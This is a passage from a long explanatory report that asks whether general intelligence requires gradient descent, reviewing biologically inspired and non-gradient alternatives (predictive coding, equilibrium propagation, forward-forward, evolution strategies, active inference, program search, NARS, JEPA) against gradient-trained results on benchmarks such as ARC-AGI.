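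According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab argues in its first research post that the standard forms of gradient descent make a network learn noise along with real patterns, because they adjust every weight after every error. The lab proposes an updated version of IDBD, a 1992 method of Sutton's that gives each weight its own step size. A weight's steps grow if successive errors keep pushing it in the same direction, and shrink if they push it alternately up and down, as noise would. In the lab's tests, the new version learned the real pattern, while ordinary gradient descent learned the noise. But IDBD also uses gradient descent to find its step sizes, so the proposal is a refinement of gradient descent.

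In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about the lab, Sutton estimates that language models cover about a quarter of what intelligence involves. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and thinks the cure lies in the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments don't show that forgetting can be cured. Nobody tested whether the networks trained on picture pairs remembered earlier tasks. In the experiment with 100 categories, the networks kept training on the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. Protecting useful neurons from replacement might help a network remember, but gradient descent can still overwrite their weights.

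Sutton was more guarded at MIT in May. He said that OaK depends on reliable continual learning, which researchers have needed for 40 years and still don't have. He gave this as the main reason he couldn't show a large-scale example of the design.

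## Comparisons with the brain, and training without backpropagation

Oak Lab's target of 20 watts comes from the human brain, the one system that most researchers accept as generally intelligent. If brains learn without gradients, general intelligence doesn't require gradients, although gradient descent might still be another way to reach it. But the brain is one of the critics' best examples, and they could no longer use it if it turned out to approximate gradients.

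### Why neurons can't run backpropagation exactly

Backpropagation uses a connection's strength to send an error back across it. In the two-weight network near the beginning of this report, the derivative for w was −4 × 2 × 2, and one of those 2s was v, the weight between the hidden neuron and the output. A computer can read v from memory, but a synapse, the junction between two neurons, carries signals mainly in one direction, so a brain would need a second connection running backwards. The second connection's strength would have to keep matching the first's as the first changed. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

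Timing is another difficulty. Backpropagation first runs the network forwards and stores every neuron's activity, then uses the stored values in a separate backward phase. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists this among the features that are hard to reconcile with the cortex, and proposes a circuit that learns continuously, without separate phases.

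Neither problem rules out an approximation of backpropagation. Suppose a forward connection has strength 3 and its backward partner has strength 1. If each learning step changes both by the same amount and also weakens each by a tenth, the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.8, then to 1.62, and so on towards zero. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) describe this mechanism in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* and add that learning doesn't generally need an exact match.

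Some neuroscientists therefore think that the cortex optimises by other means. Blake Richards, who works on both brains and AI, holds that the cortex adjusts its parameters during life to minimise one or more loss functions, according to the forum essay *Response to Blake Richards*. The essay agrees, but states flatly that backpropagation is not biologically plausible.

### Settling before learning

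Predictive coding began as a theory of the cortex, in which each layer of neurons predicts the activity of another and the mismatches drive learning. In the version that researchers use to train networks, the mismatches add up to a quantity called the energy:

E = ½ Σ (activity of a layer − prediction from the layer before)²

To learn, the network first holds its input and the correct output fixed and lets the activities in between settle at the values that minimise the energy. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at one end of its connection and the activity at the other. Both are available at the connection itself, so no separate backward pass is needed.

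Song and colleagues illustrate the difference from backpropagation with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. Their network has one input for the river, one hidden neuron, and two outputs, for sound and smell. All the weights start at 1, so both outputs are 1, but the correct outputs are now 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

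With a step size of 0.2, backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden neuron to the sound output. It also lowers the weight from the river input to the hidden neuron, which affects both outputs. At the next river, the sound output improves to 0.64, but the smell output falls to 0.8 even though it was already correct.

In predictive coding, the hidden activity h settles first. Its energy is

E = ½ [(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²]

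which is lowest at h = 2/3. Now the smell neuron, held at 1, is higher than its prediction of 2/3. This positive error strengthens the weight to smell and so compensates for the weakening of the shared weight. At the next river, sound is about 0.85 and smell about 0.97. Predictive coding has moved sound less far, but it has also done much less damage on the way. For every 0.1 that the sound output falls, smell loses about 0.056 with backpropagation and 0.017 with predictive coding.

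Song and colleagues call this principle prospective configuration, because the activities first move to roughly where they should be after learning, and the weights then change to keep them there. How much it differs from backpropagation depends on how strongly the correct answer pulls on the output. When the pull is very weak, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation. Researchers had often set up their models that way to show that brains could do something similar to backpropagation.

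In experiments by Song and colleagues, prospective configuration learned to classify pictures of clothes better than backpropagation when weights changed after every example, when there were few examples, and when the meanings of some labels kept changing. It also forgot less when training alternated between two sets of clothes, and did better on a set of small colour photographs and on three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Most of the networks had only 32 neurons in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues explain that larger networks exceeded 95% accuracy on the clothes with either rule, leaving too little room to compare them. So the advantage may matter most when neurons or data are scarce.

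They also reproduced results from experiments on people. In one, participants moved a stick towards a target while something pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the opposite way when it was red. A later test trial combined the red background with the push previously paired with blue. Afterwards, participants compensated differently on blue trials, even though the test trial hadn't shown a blue background. A backpropagation network can't reproduce this, because its "blue" neuron is inactive during the test trial and the weights leading from an inactive neuron don't change. With prospective configuration, the push paired with blue partly reactivates that neuron while the network settles, so the weights leading from it change.

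That is suggestive, but other researchers had already explained the same behaviour with Bayesian models, in which people work out the context from the evidence and then learn about it. The experiment shows that feedback can revive an absent context, but not how synapses change. Song and colleagues also compared their model with a simple feedforward network, not with one that had learned to infer contexts from a series of trials.

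### Learning from less

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. By about the age of 13, a child has heard about 100 million words, though estimates vary widely. A training set of ten trillion tokens contains perhaps 75,000 times as many. Sakana AI argues that even if scale produces AGI, we would still want systems that match the brain's efficiency with data and energy.

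The two figures don't measure the same thing. The model also learns organic chemistry, tax law and dozens of languages, which no child does. But children get more than words. They see what people are talking about, and they can ask for a biscuit and find out whether the request worked. The quantity of sensory data probably doesn't explain the difference, since children who are blind from birth also learn to talk.

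The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much of the gap comes from the way developers train models. Entrants get at most 100 million words, many of them from children's books and transcribed speech. On the competition's tests of grammar and understanding, the first year's winners outscored some models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried presenting simple material first, as one might for a child, but this mostly failed. The 2024 winner trained one network both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks.

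These models were networks trained by gradient descent, so a good part of the usual need for data can't be due to gradient descent. But the tests cover only a small part of what a 13-year-old can do with language. The models also went through the same text many times, and in 2024 the entries that used more computation tended to score higher. The competition later limited the number of passes, which makes the comparison with a child fairer, since a child hears most sentences once.

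Defenders of current methods often reply that children only seem to need so little because evolution had already provided much of the learning. This must be partly true, since a chimpanzee brought up among people doesn't learn to speak. But evolution can't have passed on a trained network the way a developer passes on a file of weights. The human genome has about three billion letters and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or roughly 30,000 synapses for every letter. The genome can instead specify a general layout, rules for learning, and drives such as hunger and curiosity. *Response to Blake Richards* attributes well over 90% of the brain's volume to learning within a lifetime, with the rest more or less fixed by the genes.

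On this view, the child's advantage comes from better built-in assumptions, like those engineers supply when they choose an architecture and a loss function.

### Is evolution an optimiser?

If much of the brain's ability comes from evolution, it matters whether evolution is a form of optimisation. In a simple case, it looks very much like one. Suppose three finches with beaks 9, 10 and 11 millimetres long leave one, two and three surviving offspring, and the offspring inherit their parent's beak length exactly. The average beak length grows from 10 millimetres to 10.33 in one generation. Selection has moved the population towards the beak length that leaves the most offspring, without anyone computing a slope.

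The resemblance breaks down when success depends on what everyone else is doing. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males take over large territories from blue-throated ones. Yellow-throated males sneak into the orange males' territories to mate, but blue-throated males guard their mates too closely for this to work. Whichever type is common gives an advantage to the type that beats it, so the population cycles through the three types, and nothing has increased when it returns to where it started.

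So selection improves organisms by a standard that changes as they, their rivals and their surroundings change. Evolution as a whole isn't an optimiser if an optimiser needs a fixed objective, although it can behave like one for long stretches. It does qualify, as does novelty search, if an optimiser only needs to keep favouring whatever currently scores higher. On that looser definition, an optimiser has already produced general intelligence once. But evolution had billions of years and an entire planet, so this is little evidence about whether gradient descent can do it in any reasonable time.

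### Why backpropagation is hard to displace

The practical case for backpropagation is that one backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. This takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, however many weights there are. The obvious alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the network again, measure the change in the loss, and repeat for each weight. For a network with a billion weights, that takes a billion extra forward passes. At a hundredth of a second each, a single training step would last nearly four months, whereas the backward pass would take about a fiftieth of a second.

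Backpropagation has requirements that brains and some kinds of hardware could not easily meet. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis, points out that the update to any weight depends on information from all the later layers, so the layers can't learn in parallel. The network also has to store its activities until the errors are passed back. Engineers who hope to build low-power chips in which each part learns from its neighbours would like to avoid both requirements.

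But learning from neighbours has its own delay. In a chain of 1,000 layers where signals travel one layer at a time, an error at the output takes at least 999 rounds to reach the first layer. Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026), in *SpatialPC*, prove that no local learning rule can avoid this kind of delay, but they also show how to shorten it. If the units lie on a flat grid, with short cuts between neighbours as well as the long chain, the minimum delay grows only with the square root of the number of units. In their design for 65,536 units, the longest chain has 65,535 links, but no unit is more than 258 steps from the output.

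A predictive coding network built this way, with 256 groups of neurons, got 97.64% of handwritten digits right and 88.10% of pictures of clothes. A 128-layer network trained by backpropagation got 97.55% and 88.03%. The arrangement reduces waiting but not the total computation, because each update took 32 rounds, each requiring about as much computation as one full pass through the network.

### Predictive coding at greater depth

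Predictive coding used to fail in networks of more than about ten layers because the errors faded before reaching the early layers. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, reliably trained networks of more than 100 layers by rescaling them. Sakana AI's method changes the settling process, and the company says it can optimise networks of up to 1,000 layers. Seely and Gould (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, give each layer a running total of its own past errors, which pushes its activity back towards its original value.

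In the bear's network, ordinary predictive coding leaves the hidden neuron at 2/3, one third below its prediction. With the running total, that shortfall accumulates until it pushes the neuron back to 1. The total is then −1, which is exactly the error signal that backpropagation would have sent to that neuron, and the weights change as they would under backpropagation. Seely and Gould prove that this happens in networks of linear neurons, provided the settling is stable. The drawback is that the smell output falls to 0.8 again. They acknowledge that their method loses prospective configuration when it settles fully, and suggest letting the running total leak away slowly as a compromise.

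Their accuracy comparisons cover networks of up to 128 layers, and show that depth is a poor guide to what a network can do. After one pass through the pictures of clothes, a narrow 64-layer network trained with their method scored 75.2%, against 61.7% with ordinary predictive coding and 76.2% with backpropagation. On harder pictures, using a standard 18-layer design, the method did much worse than backpropagation. It scored 74.2% against 90.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 19.7% against 44.9% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. The method also still sends errors back through matching weights, so it doesn't solve the weight transport problem.

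### Nudging the output

Equilibrium propagation has come closer on a large task. It lets the network settle, nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer, lets the network settle again, and compares the two states. We can test this on the one-weight network with w = 1, x = 2 and a correct answer of 6, whose derivative we already know is −16. A nudge of strength 0.01 moves the output from 2 to about 2.078, and comparing the two states gives an estimate of −15.69. If we also nudge the output away from the answer by the same amount and compare the two nudged states, the estimate is −16.01.

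Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, used this two-sided version to train a ten-layer network on the full ImageNet dataset. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of the test pictures, compared with 12.2% when it was trained with backpropagation. They simulated the network on ordinary graphics chips, and it remains unclear whether any physical device could do the settling efficiently. *PotentialEP* (2026) applies the same approach to networks that generate small pictures.

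| Method and network | Test | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seely and Gould, 64 layers | Clothes, one pass | 75.2% | 76.2% |
| Seely and Gould, 18 layers | CIFAR-10 | 74.2% | 90.4% |
| Seely and Gould, 18 layers | Tiny ImageNet | 19.7% | 44.9% |
| Prada and colleagues, 256 groups | Clothes, 20 passes | 88.1% | 88.0% (128-layer chain) |
| Kerjan and colleagues, 10 layers | ImageNet, five guesses | 86.8% | 87.8% |

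### One loss for each layer

The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains a network without sending errors between layers. Each layer has its own objective, which is to respond strongly to good examples, such as a picture of a cat labelled "cat", and weakly to bad ones, such as the same picture labelled "dog". *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) reports the first successful use of the algorithm on ImageNet. The network's top-ranked label was correct for 51.58% of pictures, and the correct label was in its top five for 75.23%. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reports 73.01% accuracy on an easier version of ImageNet with 100 categories.

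Dropping the backward pass hasn't made training faster or more energy-efficient in practice. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) found that, on simple networks, the original algorithm took 4 to 13 times as long as backpropagation to reach its best result and used 3 to 10 times as much energy.

In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) give two reasons why the gap in accuracy widens with depth. First, all the layers learn at once, so each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers before it change. Their analysis suggests that training then improves quickly but levels off short of the best result, as it did in an experiment, though they haven't proved that the plateau is unavoidable. Second, deeper layers come to represent different inputs in nearly the same way, which leaves later layers little to work with. Under backpropagation, the error signals stay varied at every layer, so extra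 layers remain useful.

### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies dispense with derivatives altogether, and researchers now apply them to large language models. The method makes many copies of a model, adds small random changes to the weights of each, and scores every copy. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the update as

new weights = old weights + α × average of (score × random change)

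where α is the step size and the scores are rescaled so that they average zero. Changes that helped get a positive score and pull the weights their way, while changes that did harm push the weights in the opposite direction. This is close to what happened to the finches, whose average beak moved towards the beaks of the birds with the most offspring.

In the one-weight network, the loss is 14.44 at w = 1.1 and 17.64 at w = 0.9, so the weight should rise. Dividing the difference in loss by the 0.2 between the two weights gives 16, the same slope that backpropagation finds. But with a billion weights, 100 random changes explore only 100 directions out of a billion, and the direction estimated from them is typically almost at right angles to the true gradient.

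For this reason, many researchers assumed that the method couldn't work on large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used it to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. *Beyond the Best Guess* describes the results as competitive with reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematical reasoning. Perhaps a pretrained model is already so close to what the developer wants that many different small changes would achieve it. Training from scratch is harder. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining needs very large populations, and that low-compute versions with only two trials per update are unsuitable.

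Evolution strategies are most useful when the score has no derivative. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model to judge its own knowledge. The score depends on how the model's answer to one question fits its answer to a separate question about whether it knows. Ordinary backpropagation handles the two questions as unrelated inputs and can't compute a gradient across them, but evolution strategies need only the final score.

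### What these methods still minimise

Each of these methods minimises or maximises some quantity. Equilibrium propagation and Sakana AI's method estimate the gradient of an ordinary loss locally. Evolution strategies estimate the gradient of a reward by trial and error. The forward-forward algorithm replaces the single loss with one for each layer, which that layer reduces by gradient descent. Prospective configuration minimises an energy, first by changing the activities and then by changing the weights. Active inference, the theory that extends this idea to whole agents, also minimises a quantity.

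Results on larger problems also give some reason to stay close to the gradient of a single overall loss. Kerjan and colleagues compared two training methods. One nudges the output, which approximates that gradient. The other moves the output part of the way to the correct answer and fixes it there, which in general doesn't follow the gradient of any objective. The two did about equally well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, but nudging did significantly better on a harder task, a shrunken version of ImageNet.

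## Working systems built on other principles

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues extended predictive coding from perception to action. In their theory, active inference, an agent acts to make its future observations unsurprising. A person expects a body temperature of about 37°C, for example, so being cold is surprising, and putting on a coat reduces the surprise. Active inference uses built-in expectations like this one, called prior preferences, in place of the reward in reinforcement learning.

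Several groups have turned this theory into software, and others have built systems on quite different principles. Unlike RECLAIM, these systems run, so we can see how well they work and whether they still optimise something.

### Free energy

The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability. To calculate it exactly, an agent would have to consider every possible cause of the observation, which takes too long in a complicated world. It can instead minimise a quantity called free energy, which is never lower than the surprise:

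F = Σ q(s) × log( q(s) / p(o, s) )

Here o is the observation, s is a possible cause, q(s) is how strongly the agent believes in that cause, and p(o, s) is the probability that the cause and the observation occur together.

Suppose a man hears tapping at his window. He had thought there was a 90% chance that only a branch was outside and a 10% chance of a visitor. A branch would tap with probability 0.2 and a visitor with probability 0.8, so the joint probabilities are 0.18 and 0.08. They add up to 0.26, which gives a surprise of 1.35. If he keeps his old beliefs, the free energy is 1.47. If he changes them to 69% for the branch and 31% for the visitor, it falls to 1.35, its minimum. Bayes' rule gives the same beliefs, so minimising free energy is a way of learning from evidence.

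To choose an action, the agent estimates the free energy it can expect under each plan. The estimate is lower for plans that should bring about what the agent prefers and for plans that should teach it something. The man might therefore look out of the window even if he doesn't want company. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) presents this as an advantage over reinforcement learning, where designers often add a separate incentive to explore.

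Active inference therefore keeps optimisation but changes the quantity being optimised, and somebody still has to specify the agent's preferences. Mylonas and Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compare it with a principle under which agents have no preferences but still optimise, trying to maximise the range of future states and actions they occupy. In small simulations with uncertain food sources, agents following this principle moved between sources depending on their energy and beliefs, while active inference agents mostly stayed near one source.

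### AXIOM

Active inference agents have often matched reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, according to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026). However, most of these applications were small and relied on assumptions written for a single task. In *AXIOM* (2025), Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, several of whom worked for the Canadian company VERSES, tried to build an agent that could learn a variety of games.

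AXIOM has no neural network. It groups the pixels of each frame into objects and gives each object a type based on its colour and shape. It describes movement with a stock of simple patterns, such as falling or sliding, and learns which pattern to expect from things like the player's action and the distance to the nearest object. If nothing in the stock fits a new observation well enough, AXIOM adds a pattern. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge similar entries. After a ball has hit the bottom of the screen in a few places and the player has lost a point each time, merging lets AXIOM predict that the player will lose a point wherever the ball hits the bottom.

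These updates reduce free energy using fixed formulas, with no gradients. To act, AXIOM imagines many sequences of moves and picks the one with the lowest total of

G = −(utility + information gain)

over the steps ahead. Suppose that one plan keeps the player near familiar objects, with a utility of −0.5 and an information gain of 0.1, and another takes it to an unfamiliar object, with −0.7 and 0.6. The totals are 0.4 and 0.1, so AXIOM explores. Once the object is familiar and the information gain has dropped to 0.1, the second total is 0.6, and AXIOM goes back to the familiar objects. The utility comes from the points AXIOM expects to score, so it does use an external reward, although active inference in general doesn't need one.

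Heins and colleagues made ten simple arcade games and used them to compare AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two neural systems known for learning from relatively little experience. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn each game. The table shows total points, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
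| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM won easily on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. It had at most 1.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. Heins and colleagues write that it matched or beat both rivals in every game, but in their own results it came last on Cross and Drive. With more play, the neural systems also improved on games where they had seemed no better than random, so AXIOM's advantage is how quickly it learns.

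It is less clear that active inference deserves the credit. AXIOM scored higher without information gain in eight of the ten games, though many of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Information gain helped on Bounce, but elsewhere it could draw AXIOM towards informative things that lost it points. The designers also built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways, then tested AXIOM on games made of plain coloured shapes. They acknowledge that engineering these assumptions by hand is a limitation, and name Atari games and Minecraft as harder tests for later.

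*Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025) repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 and got similar scores. VERSES published the report as an independent validation, but Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES. The other two worked for a consultancy, Soothsayer Analytics. The report describes DreamerV3's lead on Drive and Impact as less than 1%, although its averages for Impact are 204 and 188. In June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was ending its AI operations. AXIOM has therefore lost its main sponsor, but this is little evidence about the method, because a company can make that decision for many reasons.

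### Searching for programs

The AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems unlike those it has seen. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that a language model's success on a problem depends on how familiar the problem is, not how complex. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) conclude that deep learning needs help from program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that turns every example input into the right output.

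Suppose the programs are built from 50 operations, such as "mirror the grid" and "turn red cells blue". There are 2,500 programs with two steps, about 312 million with five and nearly 10^17 with ten. A computer can easily check a program against the examples, and a correct program works on any new grid, but trying every program soon becomes impossible as the number of steps grows. Bennett adds that search tends to run one step after another, so it makes poor use of chips designed to do many calculations at once. A neural network can help by suggesting which programs to try.

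*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system that evolves candidate programs and favours those that compress the examples best. Suppose a 40-bit program gets three cells wrong, and correcting each cell takes another 10 bits. The total is 70 bits, so a 60-bit program with no mistakes is better. A program that listed every cell might take 900 bits. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the evolution by detecting things that nearly everyone notices, such as movement, number, and whether two shapes are the same.

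AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the leading entries in the 2025 contest run by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. The top three scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at about $0.20 per puzzle. But those entries were scored on hidden puzzles, while developers can look at the public ones. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. If those puzzles were about as hard as the 2025 ones, AlexNot must have solved some that NVARC missed.

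A cheap neural network doesn't necessarily do better. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of an easier set of puzzles, from the first version of the test, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. So AlexNot is good evidence that search can be very economical. It is much weaker evidence that search can replace large trained models, as the best scores show:

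| System | How it works | ARC-AGI-2 score | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Evolves programs | 13.33% | Public puzzles, 2026 |
| NVARC | Neural network | 24.0% | Hidden contest puzzles, 2025 |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Combination | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard, 2026 |
| Frieder's system | Language model writes and tests programs | 87.22% | Contest leaderboard, December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 | Language model | 95.8% | ARC Prize's own results, November 2026 |

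Chollet was partly right about program synthesis. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an open language model separately wrote and tested programs, while another agent inspected and revised their answers. The system ran on four graphics cards without internet access. It searches for programs, but the model that proposes them was trained by gradient descent.

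Much the same happened with ARC-AGI-3, in which a player must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation it invented. When it could also run code, it wrote small tools for particular games, such as a maze solver and a program to predict where guards would move. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

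That score depended on the software around the model. Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent, since the games have fixed rules and goals while real life is much more open-ended. Still, Astra built its own models of the games, and its results count against the view that a gradient-trained model needs a separate search program to deal with unfamiliar puzzles.

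AlexNot still optimises, because it looks for the program with the best score. It searches afresh for each puzzle and needs no pretrained network. Case and Danger don't want AI research to return to purely symbolic methods. They think programs people can read and check would make neural systems cheaper and safer.

### Reasoning with too little evidence

The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) has no loss function. It stores statements together with the strength of the evidence for them, and applies rules of inference to derive new ones. Each statement has a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence:

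confidence = amount of evidence / (amount of evidence + 1)

Suppose NARS has evidence from four swans, three of them white. The statement "swans are white" then has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. A separate report of one black swan, taken alone, gives the statement a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.5. The revision rule pools the evidence. Three of the five swans are white, so the frequency falls to 0.6, but the confidence rises to 5/6, or about 0.83. No finite amount of evidence can raise the confidence to 1, so every belief remains open to revision.

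Another rule handles deduction. If "robins are birds" has a frequency of 1 and "birds fly" has a frequency of 0.9, both with a confidence of 0.9, the rule multiplies the two frequencies to get 0.9 for "robins fly". The confidence is the product of all four numbers, about 0.73, so longer chains of reasoning give less certain conclusions.

This design avoids some of the problems of neural networks that keep learning. Evidence about robins doesn't overwrite evidence about swans, because NARS stores them separately. But NARS needs its evidence as statements, and turning a photograph of a pond into statements about swans is hard. Neural networks are good at it, which is one reason researchers often combine the two approaches.

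NARS never has time to process everything, so it gives more processing time to statements that seem urgent or useful. It also favours the candidate actions it rates most likely to achieve a goal, and in that limited sense it optimises when it acts. But it can have many goals at once, which compete for processing time, and it has no single total to maximise over its lifetime. Of the systems in this section, it comes closest to having goals without maximising a single quantity.

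Tests of NARS have been modest. In 2023, Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon compared one version with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on small simulated tasks. They found that NARS was competitive with Q-learning and did particularly well where the same action could have different results. Q-learning dates from 1989, so the study doesn't show how NARS compares with current AI.

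### Predicting what matters

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a different objection, which is that current methods make systems predict every detail. In a video of a ball rolling past a tree towards a wall, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a system that tries wastes effort. He thinks it would be better to predict that the ball will reach the wall.

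His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the current frame into a short list of numbers, and a second does the same for a later frame. A third predicts the second list from the first. If the prediction is (3.1, 2.0) and the later frame gives (3.0, 2.0), the squared error is 0.01. The system can ignore the leaves if nothing about them helps the prediction.

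If the networks turn every frame into (0, 0), the error is always zero, but they have learned nothing. Designers have to prevent this collapse, for example by penalising lists that hardly vary from frame to frame, or by making the network for later frames a slowly changing copy of the one for current frames. The choice of loss matters a good deal, and they still train the networks by gradient descent.

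LeCun's former colleagues at Meta tested the approach on robots in 2025. They trained their model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train it to predict the effects of actions. In two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings, the resulting system picked up and moved a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The tasks were simple, and there were only a few dozen attempts in all.

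The robot received a picture of the goal, predicted the results of many possible actions, and chose those whose predicted results were closest to the picture. This is optimisation as a way of acting. LeCun goes further in his plan for a complete agent, which would minimise a single measure of its discomfort. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to develop models of this general kind. He rejects the objective that most language models learn from, but he keeps optimisation in all three senses.

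### Two proposals with small tests

Ibias himself tests an alternative called Synthetic Cognition. It stores a representation of each input and groups these into more abstract representations that help with new cases. He first trained it to recognise breast cancer from a table of measurements, and it got 95.32% of the test cases right. He then trained it on a table about diabetes, where it scored 69.70%. Its score on breast cancer was still 95.32%. The result was the same when he reversed the order.

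This shows that the system kept two tasks apart, which is easier than separating many overlapping ones. Two separate neural networks would pass the same test. The diabetes score is also unimpressive, because about 65% of the people in that table don't have diabetes, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about that often. Ibias also trained the system on the breast cancer data ten times over without losing accuracy. He accepts that both experiments are very limited. Storing every input would take a lot of memory if the inputs were years of video instead of the records of a few hundred patients.

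Bennett applies his principle of constraining a system as little as possible to the choice of hypotheses. Among those that fit the evidence, he prefers the weakest rather than the simplest. Suppose an apprentice gardener has only seen ferns watered, always on Mondays and when the soil was dry. Both "water any plant with dry soil" and "water ferns with dry soil on Mondays" fit what she saw. The first is weaker in Bennett's sense because it doesn't restrict her to one kind of plant or one day.

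Here the weaker rule is also shorter, but length depends on the language, as it did for AIXI's hypotheses. If there were a single short word for "a fern with dry soil on a Monday", the narrow rule could be shorter, and someone who always chose the shortest rule would pick it. The weaker rule would still apply to more plants and more days. This is why Bennett thinks simplicity is only a rough guide to which rules will work in new situations.

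In experiments on binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest hypothesis led to successful generalisation 2.1 to 6 times as often as choosing the simplest. The problem was small, however, and the experiments did not compare this rule with a trained network. Nobody has yet used the principle to build anything on the scale of a language model.

The table sets these systems against the three meanings of optimisation. "Outside check" means a test by people who didn't develop the system.

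| System | Training method | Theory of goals | Way of acting | Main demonstration | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | Reduces free energy without gradients | One quantity, combining points and information | Picks the plan with the lowest score | Ten simple games | Partial, since one of the three testers worked for VERSES |
| AlexNot | Nothing to train beforehand; evolves programs | None | Picks the best-scoring programs | 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 | The contest scored only the combination with NVARC |
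| NARS | Pools evidence, with no loss | Many competing goals | Compares the actions it has had time to consider | Small simulated tasks | Yes, on those tasks |
| JEPA | Gradient descent on prediction error | One cost, in LeCun's plan | Picks the actions that should end nearest the goal | Robot arms in two laboratories | The model is public, so others can test it |
| Synthetic Cognition | Stores and groups inputs, with no loss | None | Gives an answer without planning | Two medical datasets | None reported |
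| Bennett's principle | Picks the weakest sufficient hypothesis | A system's purpose is what it does | Follows the chosen hypothesis | Binary arithmetic | None reported |

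## The record of gradient-trained systems, and what researchers expect of them

Most of these alternatives have succeeded only on small problems, such as ten arcade games or a table of patients' records. Networks trained by gradient descent have settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but they still fail at much of the everyday work of a small research institute.

### New theorems

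On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it limits how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. Under the hypothesis, the error there can be at most about 550, and for larger numbers this limit grows only slightly faster than their square root.

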